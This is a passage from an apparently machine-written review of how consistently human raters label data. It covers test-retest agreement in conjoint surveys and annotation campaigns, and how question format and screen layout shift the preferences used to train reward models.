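None of these methods directly measures how often one person would give the same answer again. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* by repeating questions. They reran eight published conjoint studies, on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements, with 3,289 new raters. Each rater answered five questions from a study, then saw the first one again with the two options swapped between left and right.

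Test-retest agreement ranged from 73.0% to 80.7% across the eight studies and averaged 77%. If flips are independent and equally likely, this implies a flip rate of about 13%. The researchers had removed people who failed an attention check, and only a few moments separated the two answers. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the disagreement after so few questions. Each rater also completed a second set of six questions from another study, and the results were not materially different.

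Memory probably did not inflate agreement much. None of the 9,472 people in the project mentioned noticing a repeated question, even when asked to explain their choices. A bias towards options on one side does not seem to have lowered agreement much either. In two of three additional surveys, agreement was slightly lower when the options stayed on the same sides.

People answered simpler questions more consistently. In a separate survey, the researchers asked conjoint questions about political candidates and ordinary questions about party and policy, then repeated them about a week later. Agreement between the two rounds was 79.5% for the conjoint questions and between 86.7% and 97.4% for the ordinary ones. People with firm views on each issue may still answer inconsistently when they have to trade one issue against another.

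Clayton and colleagues found little sign that agreement depended on which options people saw. They estimated agreement for 48 pairs of news articles in two samples, and pairs with high agreement in one did not reliably have high agreement in the other (correlation 0.23, p = 0.11). In the kidney-allocation studies, by contrast, answers were much steadier on easy pairs.

The results may be compatible. The kidney researchers deliberately included very one-sided pairs, which are rare when facts are chosen at random. Clayton and colleagues were able to change agreement by constructing extreme and unrealistic pairs. They also averaged over raters, and a pair that is close for one person may be easy for another. With roughly 50 answers per pair in one sample and 100 in the other, chance alone would typically move the estimates by about six and four percentage points, so the test could also miss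 moderate differences.

Younger, non-white and male raters tended to be less consistent, and the differences between groups were similar in both samples (correlation 0.85). Ghafouri and colleagues, by contrast, report that demographic traits barely predict inconsistency in ratings of AI.

### Correcting survey results for flipped answers

Random flips do not cancel out when people choose between two options. Suppose that 70% of raters truly prefer A and test-retest agreement is 80%, which implies a flip rate of 11.3%. Of every 100 raters, about 62 of the 70 who prefer A choose it, and about three of the 30 who prefer B choose A by mistake. Support for A therefore appears to be 65.5%, and it will stay near that figure however many raters the developer adds.

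In general, with a flip rate e,

observed support = true support × (1 − e) + (1 − true support) × e

Clayton and colleagues solve this for the true figure:

true support = (observed support − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the example, (0.655 − 0.113) / 0.774 gives back 0.70. The correction always moves support away from 50%. In a Bradley-Terry model, it would widen the reward margin between A and B from 0.64 to 0.85. It would not change the order of the options, as long as the flip rate is the same for all of them.

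If random errors flip a share e of people's choices, the measured effect of a fact on those choices is multiplied by 1 − 2e. In the experiment with 30 presidential choices, education and party had smaller effects at the 30th task than at the second. If random errors caused the whole decline and the flip rate was 13% at the second task, it was roughly 14% to 16% at the 30th.

Comparisons between groups can be misleading if one group is less consistent. Suppose a fact has a true effect of 20 points in a group with 90% agreement and 25 points in a group with 73% agreement. The observed effects would be about 18 and 17 points, so the less consistent group would wrongly appear less responsive. When Clayton and colleagues corrected differences between groups in the eight studies, about 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction. A developer comparing two groups of raters would therefore need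 a separate flip rate for each.

The correction can be too small when a few people cause most of the flips. Suppose that 60% of raters never err and 40% always click at random, although 70% of each group truly prefers A. Agreement is again 80%, but the average flip rate is 20%, and A appears to have 62% support. Correcting with a flip rate of 11.3% would raise this only to 65.5%, short of the true 70%. If the careless raters have no preference, the formula would count some of them as supporting an option, because it assumes that everyone prefers one.

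The researchers also suggest a way to estimate agreement without repeating any questions. They measure how often a person gives the same answer to two different questions, track how this changes as the questions differ in fewer facts, and extend the trend to zero differences. The estimates were close to those from real repeats in all eight studies. Chatbot answers do not come as lists of facts, so applying this method to preference data would require another reliable measure of how different two comparisons are.

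### From surveys to labelling shifts

The finding most relevant to reward models is that attentive people contradict themselves on about a quarter of closely spaced repeats before they have had time to tire. Shorter sessions can prevent only the errors that fatigue adds, so developers should not assume that they will remove most inconsistency.

The small declines over 30 tasks are weaker evidence of how people perform in labelling shifts that last for hours. Prediction errors for the least stable raters seemed to grow during Keswani and colleagues' 60-question sessions, so a 30-task survey could miss a decline that starts later or affects only some people.

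Labelling also gives raters less chance to benefit from practice. A conjoint table keeps the same layout and subject, while each new prompt may cover a different subject and require reading two long answers. The filler experiments suggest that people can find important facts among many trivial ones, but those facts were short and clearly labelled. An error in the fourth paragraph of a chatbot's answer is easier to miss. Bansak and colleagues caution that fatigue may be greater or start sooner with complex subjects, inexperienced people or weaker incentives to pay attention.

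The way raters are paid may increase the difference. The Mechanical Turk raters received $1.25 for the whole survey, so rushing could raise their hourly earnings only until the survey ended. Someone paid per comparison can earn more by rushing throughout a shift.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to shorter or longer sessions of comparing language-model outputs. PluriHarms could provide indirect evidence because each rater saw its 150 prompts in random order. Researchers could check whether ratings became harder to predict towards the end, but this would not show how the same people would have answered in a shorter session.

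A direct test would randomise the length of the session and the order of the comparisons. It would repeat some comparisons near the start and others near the end, keeping the same number of items between the two showings and swapping the left and right answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 80% to 75%, it would need about 1,100 repeats at each stage, or more if some raters are much less consistent than others. A hundred raters could supply these by each answering 11 repeats per stage. Such a fall corresponds to a rise in the flip rate from 11.3% to 14.6%.

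## Text labels over weeks: repeat labelling, falling agreement and practice

Most of the survey experiments on fatigue lasted a single sitting, whereas a labelling campaign can run for weeks. Natural language processing researchers have long paid people to label texts, for example as positive or negative, but they seldom check whether a rater would give the same label again (test-retest agreement). Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the field's main archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported it.

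In most of these papers, raters saw the repeated items in the same session, when they could still remember their first answers. Fifteen papers did not give enough information to work out the interval between answers. Researchers who explained why they collected repeats usually mentioned quality control or consistency, and none suggested that a changed answer could itself be informative.

### Relabelling after two weeks

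Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest. They took 50 English texts from each of four published datasets and asked people on Prolific to label them twice, two weeks apart. The raters judged whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression referred to anything (anaphora). Of the 30 people who began, 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

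These 16 raters gave the same label 74.2% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless people did not cause the result. The researchers picked texts on which the original raters had disagreed, which probably lowered the figure.

An earlier experiment found almost the same figure with texts that the researchers had not chosen for disagreement. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) recruited 30 native German speakers fluent in English to judge whether 96 texts, half German and half English, were hateful. The raters judged the same texts again two to eight weeks later. Of the 28 who completed both rounds, 22 passed every attention check. These 22 repeated 74.5% of their labels, a kappa of 0.49. If flips are independent and equally likely, the flip rate was 15%.

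Agreement varied much more between raters in this study, from 20.0% to 91.6%. Someone clicking at random would match about half the time, so the lowest rater must have systematically reversed most answers, perhaps by confusing the two options in one round. Without that rater, the average would be about 77%.

Agreement was slightly higher when a text came back in the other language (76.9%) than when it came back in the same language (72.3%). The researchers had expected more changes in the other language, because people tend to find offensive phrases weaker in their second language. With so few texts and raters, the difference may be due to chance.

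Evidence on the effect of the interval is mixed. The review describes two papers that tested it. Li and colleagues (2010) found that raters who matched words between translations became steadily less consistent over one week, two weeks and a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found that inconsistency grew between a few minutes and a few days. In the hate-speech study, agreement did not fall further after the first two weeks. However, each rater was measured over only one interval, so the people who waited longest may have been more consistent to begin with.

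Combining raters' labels improved consistency. The majority label for each hate-speech text stayed the same 88.4% of the time. If raters change their labels independently of one another, the majority should change mainly on texts that split the group almost evenly.

### Wavering and lasting disagreement

Retests can show how much of the disagreement between people comes from individual wavering. Suppose that rater A has a probability a of calling a text offensive, and rater B has a probability b. If their answers are independent,

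disagreement between raters = average disagreement within raters + (a − b)²

For example, if a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, A's two answers conflict 18% of the time and B's conflict 48% of the time, an average of 33%. A and B conflict with each other 42% of the time. The extra nine percentage points equal (0.9 − 0.6)² and come from the lasting difference between A and B.

Averaged over texts and raters, that part is simply test-retest agreement minus inter-rater agreement. The subtraction also works for tasks with three labels:

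| Task | Inter-rater agreement | Test-retest agreement | Disagreement from lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 points |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 points |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 points |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| Hate speech (2023 study) | 64.2% | 74.5% | 10.3 points |

Across the four tasks in the later study, raters disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with their own earlier answers 25.8% of the time. Raters' inconsistency with themselves could therefore account for about three-quarters of the disagreement between them. If they remembered some of their first answers, the true share is higher. Lasting differences between raters were largest for entailment, which researchers often treat as an objective task.

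Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to classify individual texts. A text with low inter-rater but high test-retest agreement would be subjective, and one with low agreement of both kinds would be ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels showed no significant relationship with the agreement figures. The researchers also often disagreed with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. Noise in the agreement figures may have contributed to the lack of a relationship, because each text's test-retest agreement rests on 16 pairs of answers and chance alone would typically move it by about 11 percentage points.

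### Two preference datasets without repeats

Preference datasets rarely allow this calculation. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets of human judgements on AI answers. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. The quadratic weighted kappa between raters was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

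Quadratic weighted kappa is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that raters have in common. For MultiPref, that leaves about 73% to divide between lasting differences and wavering. A test-retest kappa would show how to divide it, because a rater's lasting tastes raise agreement with that rater's own earlier answers but not with other people's. Two invented test-retest kappas show how much the answer could vary:

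| Dataset | Variation that raters share | With a test-retest kappa of 0.5 | With a test-retest kappa of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 27% | 23% lasting differences, 50% wavering | 63% lasting differences, 10% wavering |
| HelpSteer2 | 39% | 11% lasting differences, 50% wavering | 51% lasting differences, 10% wavering |

Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement reflects individual taste. They read examples where raters disagreed and listed the likely causes. Differences in the amount of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref examples and 44% of the HelpSteer2 examples, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%.

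These causes describe how the two answers differ, not whether each rater's preference is stable. One example is a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, with answers of 356 and 53 words. Raters with fixed but opposite preferences about length would produce the same disagreement as raters who waver, and it would be listed under the same cause.

The remedy depends on whether raters disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, to represent users with different views. Without repeat labels from the same rater, that range would also include each rater's inconsistency, and an answer that people find hard to judge could be confused with one that divides them.

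### Seven batches of Setswana tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling campaign that deteriorated. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they labelled the rest in seven batches of 500 between March and May. The software recorded the time of every label and hid each student's labels from the others.

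Inter-rater agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, was between the fourth and fifth batches. These are free-marginal kappas, so with five labels the raw agreement between two students fell from about 94% to 68%. The kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale but obscures the low agreement in the last three batches.

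The researchers found no sign that harder tweets caused the decline. Kappa barely varied with a tweet's length, or with whether software identified Setswana as its most likely language. But neither measure captures irony or indirect criticism, which the researchers think make it hard to tell negative tweets from neutral ones. About 70% of all conflicts were between negative and neutral labels, by calculation from the published figures. Raters who gradually moved the boundary between the two labels in different directions would also disagree more, even if none of them was tired.

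Abdulmumin and colleagues cite longer runs of identical labels as evidence of fatigue. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. The rise was consistent for two of the students and weaker for the third. A tired rater who stops reading and keeps choosing "neutral" would produce this pattern.

But run length also depends on how common each label is. If the tweets come in random order, a careful rater's average run is

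1 / (1 − the sum of the squared label shares)

In the finished dataset, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an expected average run of 1.62 identical labels. A careful rater would produce about eight runs of five or more in every 500 tweets. If a later batch were 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral, the expected average would rise to 1.85 without any fatigue. Researchers could control for the mix of labels by shuffling each student's labels within a batch and checking whether the real runs were longer than the shuffled ones.

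Labelling speed did not predict agreement well. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch. But the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when kappa was stable, and speed had levelled off before kappa dropped in the fifth. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. Two opposite effects could have cancelled out, since raters may disagree because a tweet is difficult, which slows them down, or because they rush and misread an easy one.

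### Labels given within a minute of each other

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Equivalent raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

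Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who labelled a tweet at about the same time had similar energy levels and interpreted borderline cases in the same way. They recommend that raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label together in online sessions.

The comparison does not separate the effect of the time gap from the effect of the batch. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh, so tweets with long gaps came disproportionately from the batches with poor agreement. Suppose every tweet in the last three batches had a gap of more than a day, and the other tweets with gaps of more than a day had the fourth batch's kappa of 0.82. Differences between batches alone would then give the long-gap tweets a kappa of about 0.68, close to the actual 0.65.

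Exams could explain both the long gaps and the poor agreement. The fifth batch fell at the end of a university quarter, when students had tests and assignments. The researchers suggest that this pressure spread the students' work over more days. It could also have made them more tired or less careful, in which case a 48-hour deadline might reduce agreement further.

Conferring could explain the kappa of 0.98. Differences between batches cannot easily explain it, because even the first batch reached only 0.92. Three people working separately would be very unlikely to label 901 tweets within a minute of each other. Suppose two students start together, see the tweets in the same order, and take 15 seconds per tweet on average, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds. After 50 tweets they would typically be two or three minutes apart. Many tweets should then have gaps of one to 60 minutes, but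 only 120 do.

The students may therefore have sat together and labelled the tweets at the same time, or the recorded times may be wrong. The software hid their labels from each other but could not stop them from talking. If they discussed their answers, the 0.98 shows that they reached a consensus but is weak evidence of how reliable each student was. Shared sessions could then raise kappa without improving the labels.

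Gradual drift also fits the table poorly, since kappa was the same for gaps of a few minutes as for gaps of several hours. If each student had drifted separately, labelling at the same time would not have increased their agreement. It would do so only if something affected all the raters alike, such as a conversation or the day's news.

Abdulmumin and colleagues released the times along with the labels, so others could compare short and long gaps within the same batch. The students could also relabel some of the 901 tweets alone. If they had conferred before, they should change many more of those labels than expected from a kappa of 0.98.

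### Raters who improved with practice

Agreement does not always fall over a labelling campaign. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to find 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues aimed at adolescents. The raters included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each rater labelled 30 texts in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the fourth week.

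The raters took 5.9 minutes per text in the last round, down from 6.6 in the first, and became more confident. But they reported a heavier workload and more frustration, and rated their own performance lower. The researchers see this as a normal stage of learning, when people become more aware of their mistakes, although tired raters might report much the same.

Many labels changed between the two rounds. Test-retest agreement was 0.442 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets of techniques. Some changes looked like refinements, such as replacing the vague technique "liking" with the more specific "labeling". But inter-rater agreement had hardly changed by the last round (0.319 to 0.327, not significant), and it should have risen if raters were learning a shared standard. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and stayed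 level among the others.

Markiewicz and colleagues also tested whether the later labels were better for training AI models. They gave 30 labelled examples to the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 and measured how closely its answers matched the raters' labels for other texts. The score was 0.536 with examples from the last round and 0.521 with examples from the first. When they fine-tuned a smaller model, the gain from using later labels was 0.007.

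These small gains do not show that practice made the labels more accurate. The same raters produced the test labels during the middle two weeks, after the researchers had held a session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. The first-round labels came before this session and the last-round labels came after it, so the later labels may have matched the test better because the raters had settled on the same conventions. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset paper that appears to come from the same project, releases 749 pairs of first and repeated labels, which other researchers can use to examine the changes.

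Clearer instructions can also raise agreement, and the gain can be mistaken for an effect of practice. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, agreement between three raters rose from an alpha of 0.018 in the first training set to 0.454 in the third, but the researchers had tightened the guidelines between sets. One rater's work still tended to get worse towards the end of each set, which the researchers attributed to lapses in attention or mental overload.

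Labels can change even when the labeller has long been familiar with the task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert had devised the scheme and repeated the work at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the functions were only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later than before. The study covers only one person and an unusually interpretive task, but unfamiliarity with the categories cannot explain the changes.

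### Hidden repeats

Researchers can check raters during a campaign by repeating earlier items without telling them. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of a phrase that has become much more common in research papers. Two of the researchers judged whether 1,000 uses of the phrase were annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers.

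One rater kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67. The direction of the changes helps distinguish wavering from drift. A wavering rater should switch labels to "annoying" about as often as away from it, while a rater who is becoming more irritable should mostly switch them to "annoying". The first rater switched three labels to "annoying" and four away from it. The second switched two to it and none away, which is too few changes to mean much.

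The repeats could still have missed a real shift between batches, because both showings of each repeated item were in the same batch. The second rater found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have tested directly for a shift. The sample was also small, since a shift of that size would change only three or four labels out of 80.

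Counting near matches as agreement can also make raters look steadier than they are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two AI responses from 1 to 5, and every repeated score was within one point of the original. But different raters' scores were also within one point of each other about 78% to 84% of the time, so agreement within one point is an easy standard to meet.

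### Telling fatigue, drift and learning apart

A single retest at the end of a campaign cannot tell fatigue, drift and learning apart. Researchers would need to show some items twice early on, others twice near the end, and others once at each stage. The expected agreement for three invented raters choosing between two labels shows why:

| What happens to the rater | Both showings early | Both showings late | One early, one late |
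|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue: the flip rate rises from 5% to 15% | 90.5% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Learning: the flip rate falls from 15% to 5% | 74.5% | 90.5% | 81.5% |
| Drift: the flip rate stays at 5%, but the usual answer changes on 10% of items | 90.5% | 90.5% | 82.4% |

A simple before-and-after retest measures only the last column, which is almost the same for all three raters. The other columns distinguish the raters, provided that they don't remember the repeated items and that the early and late items are equally difficult.

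Campaigns without repeats have to rely on less direct signs, each of which has other possible causes:

| Sign | What it may indicate | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Falling inter-rater agreement | Fatigue, or raters drifting apart | Misses raters who drift together; harder texts or a new rater can also cause it |
| Rising inter-rater agreement | Learning | Clearer instructions, conferring or a shared shortcut can also cause it |
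| Longer runs of identical labels | Fatigue | Misses random clicking; a change in the mix of texts can also cause it |
| Faster work | Fatigue or learning | Does not separate the two |
| Recovery after a break | Fatigue | Misses boredom with the whole campaign |
| Closer match to known correct answers | Learning | Unavailable when raters are judging taste or values |

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement between the raters dropped to 39% in the third round, when a new rater joined. The new rater labelled 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning raters labelled 30.0% and 24.7%. The drop had nothing to do with tiredness, but anyone looking only at the agreement for each round could have mistaken it for fatigue.

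Learning is hardest to recognise when it changes a rater's usual answers. A rater who learns to notice subtle manipulation will contradict their earlier labels, just as a drifting rater would. Where correct answers exist, researchers can check which labels are closer to them. Preferences usually have no such standard, so repeat labelling can show that a rater's answers have changed but not whether the new ones are better.

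Changes in the flip rate are easier to measure. A campaign would need about 85 repeats at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in test-retest agreement from 90.5% to 74.5%. The three Setswana students could have reached that total with fewer than 30 repeats each per stage, although pooling their answers could hide a decline in just one of them.

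## Ratings, rankings and screen layout: how the form of a question changes the answer

Hidden repeats show whether a rater gives the same answer when the question stays the same. But a rater who is consistent within each question format may still give conflicting answers when developers ask about the same AI outputs in different formats. In PluriHarms, rewording the requests changed some harm ratings. Answers can also depend on whether raters score outputs one at a time or in pairs, which label they see first, and what help they have.

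### The same answers rated and compared

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected judgements on the same AI answers in two formats. In one, raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. In the other, which the researchers call rankings, raters saw two answers to the same request and chose the better one or called them equal.

To compare the formats, the researchers turned the ratings into preferences. An answer rated 5 beats an answer rated 4, and equal ratings count as a tie. For each pair, consistency C is

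C = 1 if the ratings and the direct comparison give the same result (first answer, second answer or tie)

C = 0 otherwise

The average of C is the share of pairs on which the formats agree. Researchers also convert ratings this way in practice. For example, Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2.

People judged 500 pairs in both formats, and the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000:

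| | Human raters | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a preference in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The formats therefore disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) But about three-quarters of the human disagreements involved a tie in one format, which need not be a contradiction. A rater who thinks one answer is slightly better may give both a 6, because the scale has no finer steps, and then pick the better one in a direct comparison. The comparison screen also labelled the tie option "Use Sparingly", while nothing discouraged raters from giving two answers the same score.

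The ties from GPT-3.5-Turbo arose differently, because Bansal and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order. The published prompt let it choose only one of the two answers, so the order apparently decided the result in all of the 47.1% of comparisons recorded as ties.

Opposite preferences are the more serious problem for a reward model because they reverse the training label. Among pairs where both formats produced a preference, the preferences conflicted 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

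### How much of the mismatch comes from the format

Bansal and colleagues recruited 26 raters on Mechanical Turk and assigned 13 to each format. The mismatch in the human figures therefore includes ordinary disagreement between different people, and is not evidence that individuals contradicted themselves. Four raters judged every item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three.

Raters also often disagreed within the comparison format. The researchers checked how often a fourth rater matched the combined answer of the other three, giving half a point when only one side recorded a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule gives 63.1% agreement between the two formats (40.6% plus half of 45.0%), so the formats agreed about as well as raters using the same format did. The format may still have had some effect, because combining three people's answers on each side should have removed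 some of the noise. A second group of 13 raters repeating the comparisons would have been a better baseline.

Ratings and comparisons conflict partly because some answers are close in quality. When the two formats agreed on a preference, the answers' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 points when the formats gave opposite preferences. Raters in the comparison format also disagreed with each other more on the pairs where the formats conflicted. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern for noisy choices between similar outputs, whatever the format.

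The researchers also argue that raters attend to different qualities in each format. They asked separate groups of raters to explain their judgements on 50 requests. One request was for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with strict rules on length and on how often their names could appear. Two of the three raters who compared the answers preferred the second. One liked it for making a riddle out of the task and found the first boring. Raters who scored the answers one at a time gave the first 4, 4 and 5, but gave the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because it broke the rules.

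Raters may check a single answer against the instructions but look for differences when they see two. The evidence for a general pattern is weak, however. According to the paper's abstract, raters gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy in comparisons. In this example, the raters who made comparisons favoured the denser answer, while those who gave scores penalised it.

The idea that a question's form changes the answer resembles Slovic's account of constructed preferences, in which people can choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. To show the same effect with AI answers, a study needs the same person to both rate and rank them.

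### How the format carries over to the reward model

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether question format affects a trained reward model. They had too few human judgements for training, so they used judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead. The results therefore show how question format affects a reward model, but not how human inconsistency does.

One reward model learned from 24,600 ratings. The researchers rescaled each rating to a number between 0 and 1 and trained the model to minimise

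loss = (σ(score) − rescaled rating)²

The other learned from comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, after the researchers had removed the ties. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers that the language model Alpaca-7B had written to each of 553 new requests. Human raters judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, again in both formats. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate:

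| How people judged the final answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Separate ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

A developer who evaluated only with comparisons would conclude that comparison data are much better for training, but that advantage disappears when the evaluation uses ratings. Bansal and colleagues say that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained on the same format. However, the 0.7-point lead for ratings is too small to distinguish from chance with 553 requests.

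The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo judges the answers. To test whether the different loss formulas were responsible, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. When GPT-3.5-Turbo compared answers, the model trained on comparisons won 47.3% of the time and the model trained on ratings won 45%. When it rated them, the win rates were 42.0% and 46% respectively, so the type of loss does not explain the reversal. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo also supplied the training labels, so each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5-Turbo's tendencies in one format and then benefited from them when the evaluation used the same format.

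If a question's format leads raters to overlook broken instructions, a reward model trained on their answers may overlook them too. An evaluation by new raters using the same format would not reveal the problem.

### The same people using both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people use both formats. They took 720 conversations from a dataset published by Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with two possible AI responses to each. The 33 raters were computer science graduate students given an hour of training. Each student scored individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, compared the same responses in pairs. Two students judged each item. The researchers deliberately left quality undefined so that the students could apply their own criteria.

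They converted the scores into preferences, as Bansal and colleagues had, and measured agreement both between raters and across formats:

| Answers compared | Same result | Opposite preferences | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters, both scoring singly | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two raters, both comparing pairs | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One rater, single scores and pair comparisons | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

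Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable than scores, although developers often prefer them for that reason. Raters agreed slightly more often when making comparisons, but they also expressed opposite preferences more often, and the kappas for the two formats were almost equal. These figures measure agreement between raters, so one format could still produce steadier answers from each individual.

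The same person reached opposite conclusions in the two formats on 12% of pairs, close to the 14.2% in the earlier study, even though that study compared different people. However, the weighted kappa across formats was 0.50, compared with about 0.2 calculated from the earlier study's human results. Differences in the training, the responses and whether the same raters used both formats may all have contributed to this gap.

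Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. Without a retest in either format, though, the mismatch also includes ordinary wavering. Psychologists separate the two with a correction based on test-retest correlations:

correlation between formats = underlying correlation × √(test-retest correlation in format 1 × test-retest correlation in format 2)

The correlation between formats for strength of preference was 0.55. If the students' test-retest correlation was also 0.55 in each format, the underlying correlation would be 1, and wavering would explain the whole mismatch. If the test-retest correlation was 0.80 in each, the underlying correlation would be about 0.69, and the formats would be measuring somewhat different things.

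The researchers also looked for items that caused strong disagreement in both formats and found few. The gap between the two raters on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with the gap in the other. They take this as evidence that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. But one pair of answers is a very noisy measure of how hard an item is, so a low correlation would be likely even if the same items were difficult in both formats.

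Adding the preferences derived from scores to the comparisons raised Krippendorff's alpha only from 0.44 to 0.45. Discarding every item with strong disagreement raised the kappas to about 0.70, but removing disagreements always raises agreement. The increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are correct, and the filtering may remove items on which people hold different values.

### Five layouts for the same tweets

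Changing only the arrangement of a question can also change the answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 people in the United States to judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three judgements of each of 3,000 tweets in every layout:

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
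|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters used both labels least often when the labels appeared on the same screen. They may have been satisficing, stopping after one label even though they could tick both. Another possible reason is distinction bias, in which people who see two options together pay too much attention to the difference between them. A rater might then treat hate speech and offensive language as alternatives, although a tweet can be both. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

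Question order also seemed to matter. In the last two layouts, raters used each label less often when its questions came second, by 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 1.7 points for hate speech. Kern and colleagues describe a larger effect in an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), where raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

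Switching the order for each tweet had less effect, with a difference of 1.4 points for hate speech and almost none for offensive language. The published test statistic for the 1.4-point difference is 5.9, which looks too large. With about 9,000 judgements per layout, ordinary sampling error would give about 2, and allowing for differences between raters would usually lower it.

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout. Like reward models, these classifiers learned from human labels. They were scored by balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy on tweets labelled offensive (or hateful) and its accuracy on the rest. On a test set that combined all five layouts, scores ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. The one-screen layout produced the weakest model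 for offensive language.

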